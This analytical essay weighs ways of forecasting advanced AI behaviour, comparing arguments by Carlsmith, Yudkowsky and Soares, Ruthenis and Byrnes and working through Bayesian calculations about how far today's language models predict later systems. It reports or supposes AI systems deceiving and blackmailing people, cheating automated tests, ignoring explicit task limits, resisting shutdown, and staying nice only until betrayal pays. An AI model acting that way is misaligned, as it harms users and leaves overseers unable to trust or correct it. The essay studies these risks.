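Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that a future agent will try to avoid being switched off. The forecaster's estimate is 10 percent based on current systems, 30 percent based on complex systems, 70 percent based on thought experiments and 80 percent based on humans. With Steinhardt's weights for these four templates, the average is 32 percent. Without humans it is 30 percent, so the human template has little effect here. Swapping the weights of current systems and thought experiments raises the answer to 45 percent.

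One reader found it hard to give weights without a more specific question, because future systems will probably be like people in some ways and unlike them in others. The reader compared the exercise to rating how pro-Israel you are from 1 to 10, and said that doing so might make you worse at answering factual questions about Israel. Steinhardt agreed that specific disagreements were better, but replied that people already had strong unstated disagreements and that rough weights were a quick way to bring them out.

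The reader is right that, for prediction, the weights should depend on the question. A forecaster should give humans a lot of weight when asking whether an AI will understand sarcasm, and almost none when asking whether it will get tired.

After Steinhardt chose these weights, "current machine learning" soon came to mean mainly systems that had learned from human writing. A forecaster who kept the same weights would therefore have started using more evidence about people, even though the weight for humans was still 0.3.

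Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that when language models deceive, threaten or blackmail people, they are generalising from the record of how people treat each other, which includes coercion as well as laws and contracts. If they are right, forecasters who use the human template should expect some blackmail. But a planner might also blackmail someone who stood in its way, so an incident of blackmail does little to show which template is better.

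Forecasters may also give the human template more weight because of the words they use. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of computer science articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common, and increasingly common in research on language models. A researcher who reads every day that models "think" and "want" may come to expect human-like behaviour without any new evidence for it.

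### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he summarises roughly as follows:

1. Current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high rewards.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider worthless.
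3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.

Carlsmith is unsure about the first step. Pretraining gives a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its behaviour, so these concepts can become part of its motives. Evolution could not have aimed people directly at genetic fitness in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes caring more likely.

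He also cites researchers who often find interpretable patterns inside models. He admits that this evidence is selective, since researchers are more likely to notice patterns they understand. His other evidence is that developers have easily produced helpful assistants whose good behaviour mostly carries over to new situations.

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count its bad behavior as evidence but not its good behavior. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people took this as a sign that AI would be hard to control, but they did not become more optimistic when later chatbots mostly behaved well. Someone could consistently claim to learn nothing from either kind of case, but anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

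Carlsmith thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first step is true. Image classifiers sometimes see things in altered pictures that no person would, yet they can be reliable enough to use. An AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations. To conclude that this will lead to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that the AI will behave strangely in situations where it could cause a disaster, and that its behaviour there will be disastrous rather than just odd.

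How dangerous a small flaw in an AI's motives is depends largely on whether those motives concern outcomes or actions. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI works extremely hard to create its ideal world, even a small flaw in that ideal may ruin the result. But an AI could instead refuse to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown, as an honest accountant refuses to forge a signature. Two accountants can disagree about exactly what counts as forgery and both still be safe to employ.

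Carlsmith acknowledges several limits to this reply. An AI that also has long-term goals may look for a harmful method that its refusals don't cover. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, but he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but he says he was speaking only for himself.

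In November 2025 Carlsmith thought that models had misbehaved mostly for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, and that nobody had seen an especially worrying case of a model pursuing a strange long-term goal. The incidents of 2026 largely fit this description, because the agents seemed preoccupied with their tests. But they also show that models can do real damage when acting on recognisable motives. Carlsmith had hoped that systems which followed instructions about as reliably as the models of 2025 might be safe enough to help with alignment research. A company would now want agents to be more reliable than that before giving them access to its servers.

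### An old conclusion with a new first step

Yudkowsky and Soares still expect advanced AI to pursue goals that people would hate. Soares's appearance on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) still covered the "alien drives" that training might produce and the analogy with evolution. Carlsmith thinks their argument is a version of an older one, in which an AI becomes dangerous because its goals are not exactly right.

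Their forecast therefore combines both templates with evidence about machine learning. The prediction that the AI will have strange drives comes from how engineers train networks, and the analogy with human evolution supports it. The prediction that the AI will pursue those drives with great skill comes from the ideal agent. Evidence from language models could undermine either prediction without affecting the other.

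The older argument often assumed that programmers would have to write down the AI's goal. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that is given a formal definition of what counts as a solution to a programming problem and might satisfy it in a disastrous way. A user can now describe a program to Claude in ordinary English, and Claude will usually write what the user had in mind. The essay concludes that language models can't cause the first kind of catastrophe Bostrom describes.

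That conclusion is too strong. The user's request may now be in English, but training still uses formal definitions. A coding model's habits, for example, come partly from automatic tests, which some models have learned to cheat.

### Are language models the right kind of system?

Carlsmith assumes that we can learn about later systems by studying today's. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that we can learn very little this way.

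According to Ruthenis, the older arguments are about systems that plan as people do but have far more processing power and different values. Ruthenis cited people as evidence that such systems are possible. People plot and deceive, the cleverest do so most effectively, and groups with almost identical beliefs have fought bitter wars. Other researchers had argued that the older arguments were wrong because language models contain no hidden plotter of this kind. Ruthenis agreed that language models contain no such plotter but concluded that they were the wrong kind of system to study, and compared studying them to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a person.

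Ruthenis thought developers could make language models a thousand times larger without producing a dangerous agent, as long as they kept the same training setup. But he thought such models would never invent whole new fields of science. He expected developers to remove this limit eventually, which would also remove the safety. They might not notice, because they would think of the new system as a slightly improved language model and remember that language models were safe.

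One reader replied that a model might plan only in its written reasoning, where people could read it, and be unable to plan seriously while computing a single token. This reader put the probability that such an AI could automate research and development at 15 percent. Another reader thought it should be much higher. The first reader also called "nearly no data" an overstatement, since researchers can design experiments on current models to study future dangers. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it. In 2025, in *A Bear Case*, he still expected that no known method of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI.

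Ruthenis expected larger language models not to become agents, but he made an exception for changes in training. The agents of 2026 weighed risks, divided up work and, in one case, invented people to deceive a software maintainer, which fits poorly with his expectation. But developers had since trained models much more heavily on the results of long tasks, and he can reasonably say that this is the kind of change he warned about.

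Ruthenis could have said something similar whatever happened. He could say that a model that behaves safely is not the kind of system he meant, and that developers must have changed something important if a model becomes dangerous. One reader worried that this rules out a safe AGI by definition. To make the claim testable, Ruthenis would have to specify in advance which changes matter.

### Nice behaviour that may not last

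Byrnes gives a more detailed reason to distrust what we see in language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence that current models are nice, but he thinks each stage of training affects this evidence differently. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how.

| Type of behaviour | After pretraining | After training on ratings | After training on results |
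|---|---|---|---|
| **Nice, and stays nice** | 45 | 90 | 70 |
| **Nice until betrayal would pay** | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| **Hostile or confused** | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Training on ratings removes the hostile and confused behaviour, so the model seems twice as nice. But raters can't distinguish the first two types, so one in ten cases of nice behaviour still hides a plan to betray. That proportion is low only because people who write nice things usually aren't plotting anything. Training on results then rewards whatever works, including lies that nobody catches. In the last column, the model still seems perfectly nice, but the proportion of nice behaviour that hides a plan to betray has risen to three in ten.

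The example depends on Byrnes being right that training on results favours betrayal. Developers could reduce the effect by fixing tests that reward cheating, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he extends the argument to superintelligence. He sees two ways an AI could accomplish impressive things. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that bring about a result it wants. He thinks language models do almost entirely the first, so there are two possibilities:

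- Language models continue to rely on imitation and never get far beyond what people have written. Somebody then builds superintelligence with a different method, which searches for results.
- Somebody changes language models so that they can get far beyond human writing. Byrnes thinks this also requires them to search for results.

He expects the first, but thinks the AI will be ruthless in either case unless somebody discovers how to prevent it. He asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. People invented language, mathematics and industry without outside help, but he thinks today's models could not do anything comparable. To succeed, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. He argues that this process would have to judge ideas by their results, and that over the centuries it would replace whatever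 the models had learned from people.

A reader pointed out that people also judge ideas by their results, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A language model might learn something like those instincts from human writing and keep them while it learned to plan. Byrnes has more reason to doubt that they would last for thousands of years in a sealed box than through the first few years in which AI systems do important research, and people could use those years to make later systems safer.

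Byrnes dismisses language models as a guide, but he draws on people as well as the ideal agent. *Foom & Doom 1* cites the human brain as proof that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as the final result. For example, a person who wants to be a good friend may put all their intelligence into being one. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky underestimates this possibility, which is one reason he considers the problem slightly less hopeless than Yudkowsky does.

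### What surprised people

Hofstadter made one of the clearest public changes of mind when he admitted he had not expected deep thinking from a network like GPT-4. Most other forecasters who describe being surprised have changed only part of their view.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind, recalls that its leaders believed an AI had to learn by acting in an environment to become intelligent. When researchers there worked on language, they mostly used it to steer agents around simulated worlds. The leaders' belief is a form of the human template, since children learn by moving around and handling things. Language models became capable without such experience, which is evidence against the belief, much as Deep Blue was evidence against Hofstadter's view of chess.

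In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin writes that she seriously underestimated the AI industry. For example, she had thought that industrial robots trained with AI weren't going to happen. But she still thinks that people and other mammals have a kind of agency that current models lack, and that an AI would need that agency to protect itself reliably or gather resources.

In February 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI, described a small change in the opposite direction. He had expected that it would be hard to keep even an AI asked to make coffee from going to extremes. After using Claude Code, a programming agent, he thought agents that do a job and then wait for the next instruction were easier to build than he had expected, though he did not think this would last forever. His guest, Byrnes, said that if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated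 how much language models could do.

The same month, Bostrom told Gulan Media that the leading models were starting to become aware of their situation and capable of strategic thinking (*Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, 2026). In 2012 he had already expected more intelligent systems to be better at recognising which intermediate aims would help them, so his view had not changed much.

These statements all predate the break-in at Hugging Face. Shapira's observation about Claude Code was correct for the work he gave it, but five months later other agents ignored explicit limits on how they could complete a task. Forecasters who had become more optimistic because of obedient coding agents should have lost some of that optimism in July.

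### The same evidence with different assumptions

A simple calculation shows why people can see the same behaviour and change their minds by very different amounts. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks the human template and the ideal agent are equally likely to be the better guide to a future system. Researchers then give a language model an easy opportunity to obtain permissions it shouldn't have, which would help with its task, and the model leaves them alone. Say this has a probability of 0.4 if the human template is right and 0.1 if the ideal agent is. The odds were 1 to 1, so they become

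0.4 / 0.1 = 4 to 1

in favour of the human template, or a probability of 80 percent.

This assumes that the language model and the future system are the same kind of thing. If they are unrelated, the observation is equally likely whichever template fits the future system. We can use 0.25 for this case, the average of 0.4 and 0.1. Let r be the probability that language models resemble the future system in the relevant way. Then:

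odds = (0.4r + 0.25(1 − r)) / (0.1r + 0.25(1 − r))

If r is 0.5, this is 0.325 / 0.175, or about 1.9 to 1.

| Chance that language models resemble the future system | Odds for the human template | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **100 percent** | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| **75 percent** | 2.6 to 1 | 72.5% |
| **50 percent** | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| **25 percent** | 1.4 to 1 | 57.5% |
| **0 percent** | 1 to 1 | 50% |

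More experiments on language models don't solve this problem. Suppose researchers proved that the human template fits language models. If the future system has a 50 percent chance of being like them, the human template has a 100 percent chance of fitting if it is and still a 50 percent chance if it isn't. The average is 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. A single observation of a system known to resemble the future one would give odds of 4 to 1.

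Ruthenis and Byrnes would choose a low value for r. Byrnes would also object to even odds for the other half, because he has a separate argument that a new kind of AI would be ruthless. If r is 0.1 and the human template has only a 5 percent chance of fitting an unrelated system, the result is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5 percent

Someone can also discount the evidence by disputing the 0.4 and the 0.1. If a patient planner would leave the permissions alone to avoid suspicion, the observation may be just as likely under the ideal-agent model, in which case the odds stay at 1 to 1 even when r is 1. Byrnes makes this point by distinguishing two kinds of niceness. The objection is weaker for an agent that cheats openly in other tests, because such a careful planner would presumably avoid suspicion there too.

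The same method makes Carlsmith's complaint more precise. Suppose a system certainly resembles the future one, and a test of it produces a serious incident with probability 0.4 if the ideal agent is the right guide and 0.1 if the human template is. An incident then favors the ideal agent by 4 to 1. A test without an incident has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, so it favors the human template by 3 to 2, and four such tests are needed to outweigh one incident. Forecasters can therefore reasonably react more strongly to one Sydney than to one well-behaved chatbot, but they can't ignore a long run of well-behaved chatbots.

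That calculation treats the tests as independent, but repeated runs of one model are not, because the model may have the same habit in all of them. If the model recognised every time that it was being tested, a hundred runs with no sign of trouble might provide little more evidence than one.

### Evidence about the resemblance

Forecasters disagree most about r, so the most useful evidence would be about how closely future systems will resemble language models. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, transformers (the design that language models use) from 2017, and chatbots trained on human ratings from 2022. Sceptics disagree about how far back the next method will branch off. Yann LeCun thinks AGI may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus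 expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Alexander estimates when a new method might appear with *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a number of years has an even chance of lasting that long again. The chance that nothing as important as transformers arrives in the next t years is then

9 / (9 + t)

because transformers were nine years old when he wrote. This gives 75 percent for three years and 50 percent for nine. A forecaster could use these figures as rough values of r, which would make language models a better guide to the systems of 2029 than to those of 2035. The rule ignores everything specific to AI, though, including the many more researchers now looking for new methods.

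Alexander is mainly interested in when AGI will arrive, and his tree tracks technical designs. Forecasters predicting how a system will think should pay more attention to what it learned from, which may matter more than its design. AlphaGo Zero used deep learning but studied no human games, so human play did not shape its choices. A completely new design that learned from human writing might resemble Claude more than a transformer that learned only from rewards would.

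Researchers can study that source directly by comparing versions of a model with different amounts of training on results. Byrnes's second possibility would look less threatening if helpful behaviour survived even when most of a model's ability came from reward. If that behaviour faded steadily as training on results increased, today's chatbots would be a poor guide to systems with much more of this training.

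A less extreme version of Byrnes's sealed box would also help. One of his readers suggested that a million copies of a model could each work for a week, and developers could train the next model on what the copies learned. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up, because each model would learn its predecessor's errors with more confidence. Another reader thought the models could avoid this by checking their results with real experiments. If several generations of models improved this way, language models would be more likely to lead to the systems that matter, and researchers could see whether the models' motives changed.

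Language models may also influence a successor that works very differently. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) predicts that transformers won't themselves become transformative AI but will speed up the search for a better design. If language models help choose the successor's rewards and training data, it may inherit some of their habits.

The resemblance also varies from one trait to another, as Steinhardt's reader would have expected:

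| Trait of language models | Reason to expect it in later systems | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding what people mean** | Any system that works with people needs it | A system that works only on physics might not |
| **Caring about human norms** | Developers want it and human writing contains it | Training on results may weaken it |
| **Exploiting flaws in a test** | Training on results can reward it | Developers are trying to remove it |
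| **Planning in readable text** | It helps with hard problems | A new design might plan without writing anything down |

A forecaster could reasonably set r at 90 percent for the first trait and 40 percent for the second. Combining them into one number would make the forecaster too cautious in predicting that future AI will understand us and too confident in predicting that it will care.
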